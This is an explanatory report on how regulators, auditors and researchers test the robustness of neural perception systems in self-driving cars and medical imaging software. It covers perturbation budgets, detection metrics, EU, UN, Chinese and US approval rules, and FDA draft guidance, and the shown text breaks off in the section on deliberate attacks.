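# How regulators and auditors test the robustness of driving and medical perception systems

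## What is a robustness test of a perception system, and who carries it out?

A perception system is the part of a product that turns sensor data into detected objects, classes or measurements. Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use one to locate pedestrians, other vehicles and lane markings in data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). Hospitals use perception software to mark possible tumours, bleeds or fractures on scans. Most of these systems now use neural networks, which learn from large sets of labelled images, so they contain no written rule that an inspector could read to see when a cluster of pixels counts as a person.

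A network that scores well on ordinary test images may do much worse in fog, behind a dirty lens, on a scanner of another make, or on an image altered to mislead it. A robustness test measures this drop in performance. The tester makes a stated change to the input, called a perturbation, and records how often the output is still correct. Manufacturers run some of these tests. Vehicle authorities, device regulators, independent laboratories and academics run others or review the results, and they differ widely in their legal powers and in how much of the product they can inspect.

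### From sensor to decision

When a car approaches a person on a crossing, its camera records brightness at several million points. Preprocessing software turns these readings into a colour image, shrinks it to the size the network accepts and rescales the pixel values, often to a range from 0 to 1. The network, called a detector, then outputs the location and type of each object it detects, with a confidence score.

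*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps in object detection. The network first proposes far more candidate boxes than there are objects. Each box has coordinates, an "objectness" score for whether it contains anything, and a score for every class. The box's confidence is its objectness score multiplied by its class score. Software discards all boxes below a fixed confidence threshold, then removes duplicates, which are boxes that overlap heavily with a more confident one. An attacker can therefore make a pedestrian vanish by pushing the right boxes below the threshold, without making the network propose something else.

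The surviving box goes through several more steps before the car brakes. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) describes how perception also predicts where the pedestrian will go, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts them into braking and steering. Missing the pedestrian in one frame may make no difference if the radar or the next frame picks them up. A tester can feed stored images to the detector alone or drive the whole car at a dummy on a track, and a bad result in the first test does not mean the car will fail the second.

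A lung scan goes through similar steps for a different purpose. The scanner measures how much X-ray radiation the body absorbs, and software turns the measurements into a stack of cross-sections. Preprocessing narrows the range of densities to the part that matters for lungs. The detector scores small regions for nodules, which are round spots that can be early cancers, and the product flags each region that scores above its threshold. A radiologist then decides what to do with the flags. Checking false flags takes up the radiologist's time, and if the product doesn't flag a nodule, the radiologist has to spot it unaided.

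### Natural corruption and adversarial examples

Natural corruptions, such as rain, motion blur, low sun and scanner noise, are disturbances that nobody designed to mislead the model. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, to make the model err. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, stress that robustness holds only for the conditions of the test, so evidence about one type of change does not establish robustness under another. For example, a detector that copes with heavy rain may still fail because of a few well-placed stickers.

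In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to cause errors, to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently found that an attacker could compute such inputs using a model's gradients, which describe how small changes to the input affect the output. One of the groups showed that this worked on deep neural networks for images, often with changes too small for a person to notice.

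To compare attacks, testers have to limit them. Write the original image as x, a long list of pixel values, and the altered image as x + δ. The list δ holds the change to every pixel, and the test admits only changes that satisfy

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖ is a distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the test allows. Researchers mostly use three distances, and they permit quite different things:

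- L0 counts the pixels that differ. The attacker may change a few pixels as drastically as he likes.
- L2 is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attacker may concentrate the change in a few places or spread it thinly.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The attacker may touch every pixel, but each only slightly.

In a greyscale image of one million pixels with values from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel by up to 8 of the 256 grey levels, which can add a faint haze to the whole picture. An L0 budget of 100 lets the attacker turn 100 pixels from black to white. The L2 size of that change is 10, while that of the full haze is about 31, so an L2 budget of 10 would allow the white pixels but not the haze. The physical size of a change also depends on how the image is scaled. If a lung product maps densities from −1000 to +400 Hounsfield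 units (the density scale of CT scanners) onto the range 0 to 1, then 8/255 corresponds to about 44 units. With a wider density range, the same budget would allow a larger physical change.

None of these distances suits road testing very well. Fernández Llorca and colleagues compare L0 changes to graffiti and L∞ changes to minor alterations across an image, and they report no scientific consensus on which distance a test of autonomous cars should use. Many attacks on driving systems instead use a patch, a printed pattern that replaces the pixels in only one region of the image. The budget is then the patch's size and position. Natural corruptions need another measure, because dense fog changes nearly every pixel by far more than any small ε. Testers usually grade these corruptions by severity.

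### How testers count errors

Robustness tests of a model that assigns one label to each image rely mostly on two numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still handles correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 images correctly before the attack and 60 after it, all 60 among the original 90. Its robust accuracy is 60 of 100, or 60%, and the attack success rate is 30 of 90, or 33%.

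The attack success rate depends on its denominator. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) defines it as the percentage of adversarial examples that cause misclassification. If the tester attacks all 100 images and counts every wrong answer, the same experiment gives a rate of 40%, because the ten images that the model got wrong before the attack count as successes.

Errors are harder to count for object detectors, because a predicted box can be partly right. The standard measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. A prediction usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU of at least 0.5. If the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels tall and the predicted box has the same width but covers only the upper 40 pixels, the IoU is 0.4, and the tester records both a missed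 pedestrian and a false detection.

These counts give precision, the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector found. Both change with the confidence threshold. To remove that dependence, the tester calculates average precision by ranking all boxes by confidence, computing precision and recall at each step down the list, and taking the area under the resulting curve. The mean over all object classes is the mAP that most papers report. Suppose a set of images contains four pedestrians and the detector returns four boxes, of which all but the third most confident are correct. Average precision is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The score also depends heavily on how much overlap the tester requires. In a test on radar images, *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026)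 gives the same unattacked detector 96.7% when an IoU of 0.5 is enough and 69.1% as an average over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

If a patch shrinks the second of those four boxes to the pedestrian's upper body, the ranking becomes right, wrong, wrong, right, and average precision falls to about 0.38, although the detector still places a box on the same three people. Cao and colleagues argue that such a fall in mAP overstates the danger, because a car would still slow down for the "smaller" pedestrian. They propose counting an attack on a pedestrian as successful only if no predicted box overlaps the true one, and an attack on an image as successful if at least one pedestrian in it disappears in this way.

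Their measure is more closely related to collisions than mAP is, but it counts even a sliver of a box at the pedestrian's edge as a detection. A system that estimates distance from the height of the box could then place the person much too far away. Crowded images are also easier to "break" than images with few people, because losing one pedestrian is enough. Still, an auditor cannot tell from a drop in mAP alone whether the car would have braked.

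The confidence threshold can change the result even more. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports attack success on images of one person at several thresholds. For YOLO11s, a small detector from a widely used family, success rose from 67.2% at a threshold of 0.1 to 83.8% at 0.7. For GDINO-Tiny, which looks for objects named in a text prompt, it rose from 4.5% at 0.1 to 81.2% at 0.4. When the threshold is higher, an attack doesn't have to lower the detector's confidence as much to succeed. A success rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless it is measured at the threshold the product uses.

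Medical studies use different terms for similar measures. Sensitivity, which is the same as recall, is the share of diseased cases that the software flags. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. If 50 of 1,000 patients have a nodule and the software flags 45 of them, sensitivity is 90%. If it also flags 95 of the 950 healthy patients, specificity is also 90%, but about two thirds of all flagged patients have no nodule. Calculating specificity requires a count of healthy cases. Healthy patients can be counted, but an image has no definite number of places where a nodule or a pedestrian is absent, so specificity can't be calculated for boxes. Detector studies therefore tend to report false detections per image, as the radar study does alongside its rate of missed objects.

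### Tests, audits and access

All of these numbers are measurements produced by tests. An audit judges whether the evidence supports a stated claim. According to Owotogbe and colleagues, such a claim must specify the model or system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions, and an acceptance criterion. An auditor can check the claim "This classifier keeps at least 85% accuracy under Gaussian noise of a given severity", but not "The detector is robust", which meets none of these requirements.

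In the example of the 100 images, robust accuracy was 60%. If the manufacturer had claimed 55%, the result would meet the criterion, but the auditor would still need to check whether the tester used the software version that customers receive, whether the images resemble the roads or patients for which the company sells the product, and whether the attack was strong enough to find failures that exist. Owotogbe and colleagues add that failures can arise from the interaction of several components, which a test of the model alone would miss, and that evidence becomes outdated as the model or its surroundings change. They drew their audit requirements from 74 publications and surveyed 128 practitioners, most of whom agreed with them, but nobody has yet shown that audits based on these requirements catch more faults.

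How far an auditor can answer such questions depends on access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, take the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from the literature on security and software testing, and add outside-the-box access as a new category:

- With black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs, and nothing else.
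- With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal information, such as raw scores or selected activations, the values that units inside the network take for a given input.
- With white-box access, the auditor can use the model's weights, activations and gradients.
- With outside-the-box access, the auditor can study how the company built the system and how people use it, through documents, code, data, logs and internal test results.

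An auditor's access is separate from the threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to know and be able to change. The two can be confused because both are described with the terms "black-box" and "white-box". Fernández Llorca and colleagues expect real attackers to have only black-box access to cars, because manufacturers keep their models secret, but want auditors to have white-box access so that they can study the worst case.

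### The institutions

A new car model in the European Union needs type-approval. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines this as the procedure by which an approval authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or component meets the relevant administrative and technical requirements. The approval authority belongs to a member state and can issue, refuse or withdraw certificates. It also designates technical services, which carry out tests as laboratories or perform assessments and inspections. Once cars are on sale, a market surveillance authority checks that they comply with the law and do not endanger health or safety. According to Fernández Llorca and colleagues, it applies the same requirements as the approval procedure, but its test methods may differ considerably.

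Other bodies assess medical software. In the EU, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices go to a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before sale. National authorities supervise the notified bodies and the market. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews manufacturers' submissions itself. In both places the manufacturer normally produces the test results and the assessor examines them, so the assessor's task is closer to an audit than to a test.

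Consumer crash-test programmes work without legal compulsion. Euro NCAP, the European one, buys cars on the open market, tests them and awards stars. The European Transport Safety Council's notice *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes the rating as voluntary. The programme's influence comes from buyers. Manufacturers can design for its tests because it publishes the procedures in advance, but this is also a weakness. Palao, Schram and colleagues concede in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* that systems built around narrow test configurations may score well and still perform worse under small, realistic variations.

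Since January 2026 Euro NCAP has therefore included such variations in its tests of frontal and lane-departure collisions, where they account for roughly 10% of the score. Another 10% or so is for harder versions of the standard scenarios, such as higher speeds. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) specifies the exact arrangements for laboratories. In one, a dark SUV is parked just beyond the path of a pedestrian dummy. Others put a traffic-sign pole 7 centimetres thick near that path, have the dummy walk at 8 km/h, or place an oncoming car with its headlights on behind the dummy at night. All of these conditions occur on ordinary streets, and none involves a pattern optimised to fool a detector.

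Outside researchers do most of the testing with such patterns. They have no power over manufacturers and usually no access to their models, so they attack a surrogate model of their own and hope that the attack also works on the manufacturers' models. Cao and colleagues, some of whom work at a vehicle-safety laboratory of the Chinese carmaker Changan, optimised their patches on a single surrogate and tried them on other detectors. Under their strict measure, which requires the detector to miss a pedestrian completely, the attack succeeded on up to 52% of images with detectors that had not been used to train it.

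## What do vehicle authorities test before and after a self-driving system reaches the road?

A self-driving system needs type-approval in the European Union and in other countries that grant approvals under United Nations vehicle regulations. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal road-safety agency mostly acts after crashes or complaints. The EU's rules require a driverless car to cope with rain, fog and glare, or to detect that conditions exceed its abilities and stop. Neither the EU nor the UN rules require a test with adversarial examples, though an approval authority has some discretion to run one.

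### Which rules apply to which car

Regulators sort cars by how much of the driving the system does. At Level 2, the system steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, it drives by itself under certain conditions, and the driver has to take over when prompted. At Level 4, it needs no driver within its intended conditions.

Most cars that can steer themselves are still at Level 2. The UN rules for these systems, published on EUR-Lex, state that a system "may not be capable of recognizing certain environmental conditions". The driver remains responsible for controlling the car and is expected to notice what the camera misses in fog.

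*UN Regulation No. 157* covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function for motorways. A version in force since January 2023 raised the function's top speed from 60 to 130 km/h. Manufacturers need a strategy for weather that shortens the range of the sensors. For example, the system may slow down, hand control back to the driver, or stay switched off.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate EU rules for vehicles that drive without any supervision. The rules apply to shuttles and delivery vehicles in a predefined area, to vehicles on a fixed route between two hubs, and to automated valet parking, where the car parks itself. Until this year, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of each type per year in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) laid the groundwork for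 ending this limit for valet parking and added tests for valet parking systems.

### What the manufacturer hands over

A manufacturer applying under the 2022 regulation first submits documentation. It describes the sensors and their placement, outlines the software architecture, explains how it chose its test scenarios and which tools it used, and reports the results with their uncertainty. It also declares that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks.

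Much of the testing depends on the operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. The manufacturer sets the boundaries and may, for instance, exclude snow or restrict the car to daylight. But the system must recognise rain, snow, fog, the time of day, the light level and the road markings. When it reaches a boundary, it must stop the car in the safest possible place.

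If the domain excludes dense fog, the manufacturer doesn't have to show that the detector finds pedestrians in it, but the car must notice the fog early. Under the regulation, the car should aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² during such a stop, which from 60 km/h takes about 35 metres. A car that recognises a fog bank only when it can see no further than 20 metres will have to brake harder or drive into road it hasn't seen. The regulation also requires the system to anticipate leaving its domain, but doesn't specify how far or how long in advance.

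The approval authority, or a technical service acting for it, then assesses the safety concept and audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the procedures the company uses to find and handle risks. It uses spot checks and tests to verify that the safety argument satisfies the regulation and that the company follows the processes it has described. The safety argument must cover hazards including missed and false detections, fog, rain, shadows and sunlight.

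The manufacturer also defines how much remaining risk is acceptable. The European Commission suggests an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. Test driving alone is too slow to confirm such a rate. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 34 years of driving day and night. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from selected scenarios, simulation and an argument about how far the results generalise, and the auditor has to judge that argument.

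### How much time the detector gets

The EU regulation contains a minimum set of traffic scenarios, and some of them come with numbers. The most useful one for judging a perception system concerns road users who suddenly enter the car's path, such as a cyclist swerving into the lane or a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. The car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment exceeds

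v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

where v is the speed of the car relative to the other road user, β the car's maximum deceleration, ρ the time it needs to start braking and τ the time it needs to reach full braking. For cars with seated and belted passengers the regulation sets β at 6 m/s², ρ at 0.1 seconds and τ at 0.3 seconds. At a relative speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.1 + 0.15, or 1.64 seconds. The car is then about 27 metres away.

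These numbers leave very little time for perception. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before entering the lane, so the detector has that long to find the person, plus the tenth of a second in which the car has to start braking. If it reacts half a second late, the car travels another 8 metres at full speed and, under the same braking assumptions, hits the pedestrian at about 36 km/h. An auditor can use this kind of calculation to translate a drop in a detector's performance into a consequence on the road, such as a higher impact speed.

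The thresholds apply "independently of environmental conditions", so a manufacturer that includes heavy rain in the domain must meet them in heavy rain. It may depart from the prescribed parameters if it documents its assumptions, shows that the vehicle is still free of unreasonable risk, and supports this with data from cars in service.

In town and on rural roads, the car also has to avoid hitting pedestrians who cross in full view at up to 5 km/h and cyclists who cross at up to 15 km/h, when it is travelling at up to 60 km/h. If something hides the person, the car only has to reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The regulation allows authorities to use Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance for these tests. Euro NCAP's 8 km/h dummy moves faster than the pedestrians the EU regulation requires the car to avoid. If the car can't avoid a collision at that speed, the manufacturer may have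 it reduce the impact instead, provided the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

The list of scenarios is only a minimum. Manufacturers have to add scenarios for critical situations they can reasonably foresee. The regulation gives heavy rain and low sun glaring into the cameras as examples, but it doesn't specify a rainfall rate or sun angle. The manufacturer chooses these values and has to justify them with evidence such as accident data or recordings of real driving.

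### Simulation, track and road

Manufacturers run most variations of a scenario in simulation, because a computer can repeat a crossing thousands of times with different speeds and distances. An authority has to assess whether the simulation tools are credible before it accepts the results. This is harder for perception than for braking. Many simulators bypass the detector and pass a finished list of objects to the planning software. A simulated car may then brake for every pedestrian, even though its detector would have missed some of them on a real road. If the simulator generates camera images, someone still has to show that the detector makes the same mistakes on artificial rain as on real rain.

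Tests with the actual vehicle provide a check on this. On a track, the tester can control the position and speed of a dummy and repeat the run. On a public road, the car encounters real pedestrians, dirt and reflections, but the tester can't produce fog on demand. The EU regulation calls for tests of the most relevant scenarios and allows the authority or its technical service to test any of the performance requirements. The authority can therefore check the car's ability to detect pedestrians instead of relying on the manufacturer's claims.

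The new tests for valet parking are the most specific about perception. In one, the tester covers the sensors that monitor the car's path while it is moving, and later uncovers them. In another, the tester cuts a sensor's data connection. In a third, the tester places objects that are difficult for the sensors at random in the car's path, such as ones with a very uniform surface, a reflective surface or little contrast to the background. All three tests perturb the perception system, and the third comes close to an attack because the tester picks objects that exploit the sensor's known weaknesses. However, none of the tests use a pattern computed to fool the network that interprets the sensor's data.

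The manufacturer and the approval authority decide much of how these tests are applied. In one test, the tester puts the "smallest relevant object" in the vehicle's path at up to eight kinds of location, including behind a curve and at the top of a ramp. The European Commission defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the feature can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies its size. If the manufacturer chose an object the size of a schoolchild, the test wouldn't show whether the car stops for a toddler. The approval authority could object, since it sets the criteria for passing and may require more scenarios within the design domain, but another country's authority might not.

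### After approval

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles in service and report safety data to the authority. The 2022 regulation also requires the car to record certain events, including the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision and a stop at the boundary of the domain. Each entry contains the reason, date, time and position, and the software version must be identifiable.

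These records are of limited use for studying perception errors because the required entries don't include camera images or the detector's output. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then jumps out of the way, the car doesn't brake or collide, so it records no event. An authority will learn of such near misses only if the manufacturer looks for them in other data or somebody complains.

Software updates raise a related problem, because a retrained detector may fail on different images than the old one. According to a document on AI in vehicles, summarised by the regulation-tracking service GlobalAutoRegs, regulated safety systems don't keep learning on the road. When the manufacturer retrains the model, it creates a new version, which it must validate again before distributing it under UN rules on software updates. In principle, then, evidence of robustness applies only to the version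 tested.

### The new UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations voted for the first global rules on driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The forum passed the same requirements under two treaties. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, countries recognise each other's approvals, so a vehicle approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. A 1998 agreement, to which the United States, Canada and China belong, doesn't provide for such recognition.

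UN Regulation 185, the version of the rules for the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force, although many reports described the rules as adopted. The United Nations (2026) notified the agreement's 62 parties of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them (at least 13) object within six months. That many objections seem unlikely, since AFP reports a unanimous vote with more than half of the parties taking part, and the secretary of the responsible working party expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

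The text is much less specific about perception than the EU's. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes a draft of the parallel regulation under the 1998 agreement, which requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events relevant to its performance" of the driving task. The law firm notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. It has no equivalent of the EU's 1.64 seconds and no list of fog densities. The general standard, according to UN News (2026), is that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

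The manufacturer submits a safety case rather than passing a fixed set of tests. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes a safety case as a structured set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The manufacturer also has to show that its simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, have its safety management audited, and report serious occurrences once the vehicles are in use. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass criteria.

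There is a good argument against a fixed list of tests, which would have the same weakness as Euro NCAP's older procedures and would soon be out of date because the technology changes so quickly. But without one, much depends on the auditor. One authority may accept "we tested in fog" while another asks how dense the fog was, how many pedestrians the detector missed and whether the simulated fog resembled real fog. Because of mutual recognition, the less demanding authority's decision then holds in dozens of countries.

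A guidance document is meant to help authorities interpret the rules more consistently, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the working party was still revising it in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs also reports plans for at least two rounds of amendments to the rules. Those amendments would be an obvious place for common minimum tests of perception, if regulators want them.

### China's mandatory standards

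China has chosen binding national standards. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China led the drafting of the global regulation's core contents and planned to add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 at home. It published the resulting standard, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, this turns a voluntary standard from 2024 into a condition for selling passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or 4 systems. The new standard excludes automatic parking, for which the EU has written its most detailed perception tests.

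China's standard takes effect for new vehicle types on 1 July 2027 and for all types a year later. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that manufacturers have to carry out simulation, field and road tests during development. They also have to maintain safety procedures throughout the product's life, so the standard, like the UN's rules, covers how the company works.

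China also regulates the Level 2 systems that most buyers use. From 1 January 2027, a separate mandatory standard will apply to combined driver assistance, which steers and controls speed at the same time. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists requirements for functions, data recording, safety guarantees and user training. In the EU, by contrast, EUR-Lex describes the UN's technical requirements for driver assistance as voluntary, applying if the manufacturer fits such a system.

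### Where a deliberate attack fits in

The EU's regulation on driverless vehicles deals with deliberate interference mainly by referring to UN Regulation 155, the general rules on vehicle cybersecurity. These require manufacturers to run a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks for each vehicle type and test whether their countermeasures work. An annex lists threats, including spoofed messages and manipulated software updates. The EU regulation applies these rules to protect the system from "unauthorised access", which fits a hacker who breaks into the car's network but not someone who tapes a printed patch to a lamp post, since that involves no access. The manufacturer may well include patches in its risk assessment, and an authority may ask why if it hasn't, but no article requires either of them to test the camera with one.

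An authority that wanted to test a system against such patches could rely on its power to test any performance requirement, including the duty to detect pedestrians. It might also point out that a competent human driver would not overlook a person because of a coloured pattern nearby. The manufacturer could fairly reply that the EU regulation covers only reasonably foreseeable critical situations. But under the same regulation, the values used in critical scenarios shouldn't be limited to those already found in databases, so it isn't enough to say that nobody has yet caused a crash this way. The outcome would depend on whether the patches work against cars on real roads, and the laboratory evidence on that is mixed.

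In 2021 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recommended regular security assessments of the AI models in automated vehicles throughout their life. Five years later, the Commission's amendment on valet parking includes tests with covered sensors and awkward objects, but none with adversarial examples.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, on robustness and cybersecurity, mentions adversarial examples, but the act applies to vehicles only indirectly. Most of its duties do not apply directly to products covered by the EU's vehicle-approval laws. When the Commission writes new technical rules under those laws for AI systems that serve as safety components, it must "take into account" the act's requirements for high-risk systems, a wording that leaves it considerable freedom. Both regulations on driverless vehicles are technical rules of this type.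 The recitals of the March 2026 amendment don't refer to the AI Act, so any effect on perception tests will have to come from later amendments.

### The United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards instead of applying for type-approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can check this afterwards, investigate possible defects and press for a recall. *An Overview of the NHTSA Office of Automation Safety Activities* (Balk, 2026) lists the federal responsibilities as safety standards, exemptions, vehicle defects and research. States have their own laws on automated vehicles.

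NHTSA looks at some driverless vehicles in advance, mainly when a manufacturer seeks an exemption from federal standards. Several of these standards assume a human driver, so a manufacturer that wants to leave out the steering wheel may need an exemption. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) invites comments on interim guidance for commercial deployment exemptions, as part of a policy that combines safety with the removal of regulatory barriers. A driverless car that keeps its steering wheel and pedals and meets the existing standards needs no exemption.

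The global rules could change this, but not automatically. The United States voted for the version under the 1998 agreement. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is then expected to start its own process to adopt all or part of the text, or to tell the forum why it can't. NHTSA had asked the public, among other things, whether the draft's test procedures were technically feasible and whether they conflicted with existing American standards. If the United States adopts the safety case requirement, it will still have to decide whether anyone examines the safety case before the cars go on sale.

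For now, questions about perception tend to come up after crashes. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that relies on cameras. The agency had identified four crashes in which the system was on and the car entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The investigators set out to establish whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond appropriately. The case began as a preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage, which NHTSA can follow with an engineering analysis and then a recall request.

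In the EU, the manufacturer of a driverless car has to answer the same question before approval. But Full Self-Driving requires a driver to watch the road, and the UN rules for such systems also rely on that driver to notice the fog.

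## What do medical regulators ask of software that reads images?

Vehicle authorities can test a car on a track, but the FDA and the EU's notified bodies mostly rely on the manufacturer's own test reports. They want to know whether the software works with patients, scanners and hospitals like those it will be used with after sale. No general US rule requires manufacturers to measure how their software performs on adversarial examples. The EU's AI Act will require measures against them "where appropriate", but for medical devices only from August 2028.

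### The route to the American market

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices since 1995, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most of the devices went through the 510(k) procedure for moderate-risk products, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" in intended use, technology and test performance to one already legally on sale. Novel products of low or moderate risk go through the De Novo procedure. High-risk products need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer has to develop clinical evidence.

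The 510(k) comparison affects what evidence the FDA sees. A new nodule detector has to perform comparably to an older product. If the older product's manufacturer never reported how scanner noise affected its software, the comparison gives the new detector's manufacturer little reason to report this either.

The FDA can also exempt some types of moderate-risk devices from the procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service, such an exemption had been under consideration for several types of AI radiology software. If the software were exempted, no reviewer would see any robustness evidence before it was sold. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA* that in April 2026 the agency rejected a petition to partially exempt certain software products.

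### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), which is still a draft, describes what the agency would like to find in a submission. The FDA had the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal year 2027. Even the final version won't be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance marks a recommendation, and a manufacturer can meet the legal requirements in another way.

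The draft recommends giving reviewers a lot of outside-the-box information. The manufacturer should describe the model and its training in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one, explain how the thresholds were chosen, and report any differences between the version it tested and the version it will sell.

If the product rejects unsuitable images, the submission should describe how. The software has to recognise when an image is too blurred to use, but it does not have to find a nodule in that image. Similarly, a driverless car has to recognise when it reaches the boundary of its design domain.

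### Sites and scanners

The draft is most specific about where test images should come from. They should generally come from hospitals that didn't supply images to develop the model, and one hospital is usually not enough. Using at least three geographically diverse American sites "may be appropriate".

The FDA worries that a network may learn features peculiar to its training data instead of signs of disease. If one hospital treats most of the cancer patients in the training set, for example, the network may learn to associate that hospital's scanner with cancer. It would then do well on new images from that hospital but badly on images from elsewhere.

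Developers may clean up their training images, but they should process test images only in ways that match real use. A manufacturer that removes every blurred scan from the test set can't claim to know how the product performs on the blurred scans a hospital produces. Developers also shouldn't have access to the test images while they build the model, or adjust it after seeing the results.

The manufacturer should report results separately for each site and each make of scanner or camera, as well as by sex, age and other patient characteristics. An overall figure can hide poor performance on one machine. Suppose a test set contains 200 patients with nodules, 150 from scanner A and 50 from scanner B. If the software finds 141 of the scanner A patients and 39 of the scanner B patients, its sensitivity is 90% overall, but 94% on scanner A and only 78% on scanner B.

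The draft recommends "reasonable numbers" of patients in each subgroup, but a subgroup doesn't have to be large enough for a statistically firm result unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. If only ten patients with nodules were scanned on scanner B and the software found nodules in eight, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide for a reviewer to tell whether the software works on that scanner.

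Tests at several sites also cover only the differences between those sites. If all three hospitals use new scanners from the same company, the results reveal little about how the software would perform on a ten-year-old scanner from a competitor. A perturbation test can help, because the tester can add a known amount of noise to the same images and measure how much sensitivity falls.

The draft is much vaguer on such tests. It recommends that manufacturers assess robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" and conditions of use, "as appropriate", depending on the risk. It doesn't specify which changes to test, how severe they should be, or how much loss of sensitivity is acceptable. The manufacturer therefore decides how much noise is foreseeable, much as a carmaker decides how heavy to make the rain in its scenarios.

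The draft also encourages studies of repeatability and reproducibility, which show how much the output varies when the tester repeats a measurement under the same or different conditions. These studies can use a phantom, an object with known properties that stands in for a patient. If a phantom contains an 8-millimetre sphere, and the software measures 7 millimetres on one scanner and 9 on another, the difference can't come from the patient. Phantoms test the scanner and the software together, but they look much simpler than a diseased lung.

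### Software and radiologist together

For software that assists a radiologist, the main evidence usually comes from a reader study. Radiologists interpret scans with and without the software, and the manufacturer compares the results. The comparison is closer to what matters for patients than the software's accuracy alone, because a nodule the software misses does no harm if the radiologist spots it anyway.

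But reader studies are poorly suited to testing many perturbations. If five radiologists each read 200 scans twice, the study needs 2,000 readings. Repeating it at ten combinations of noise type and severity would take another 20,000. Manufacturers can run the software alone on the noisy scans with far less work, but this test doesn't show whether a radiologist would notice the software's additional errors.

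Both kinds of study need a reference standard, the best available account of which patients have the disease. When clinicians provide it, the FDA asks how many took part, how they settled disagreements and how much their judgements varied. This variation also affects robustness tests. If experts often disagree about faint nodules, a fall of two percentage points in measured sensitivity may be due more to the labels than to the software.

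### Deliberate attacks

The FDA's draft treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity issue. It lists seven AI-related risks that cyber threats can affect, including model evasion (attacking the model with adversarial examples), data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and theft of the model.

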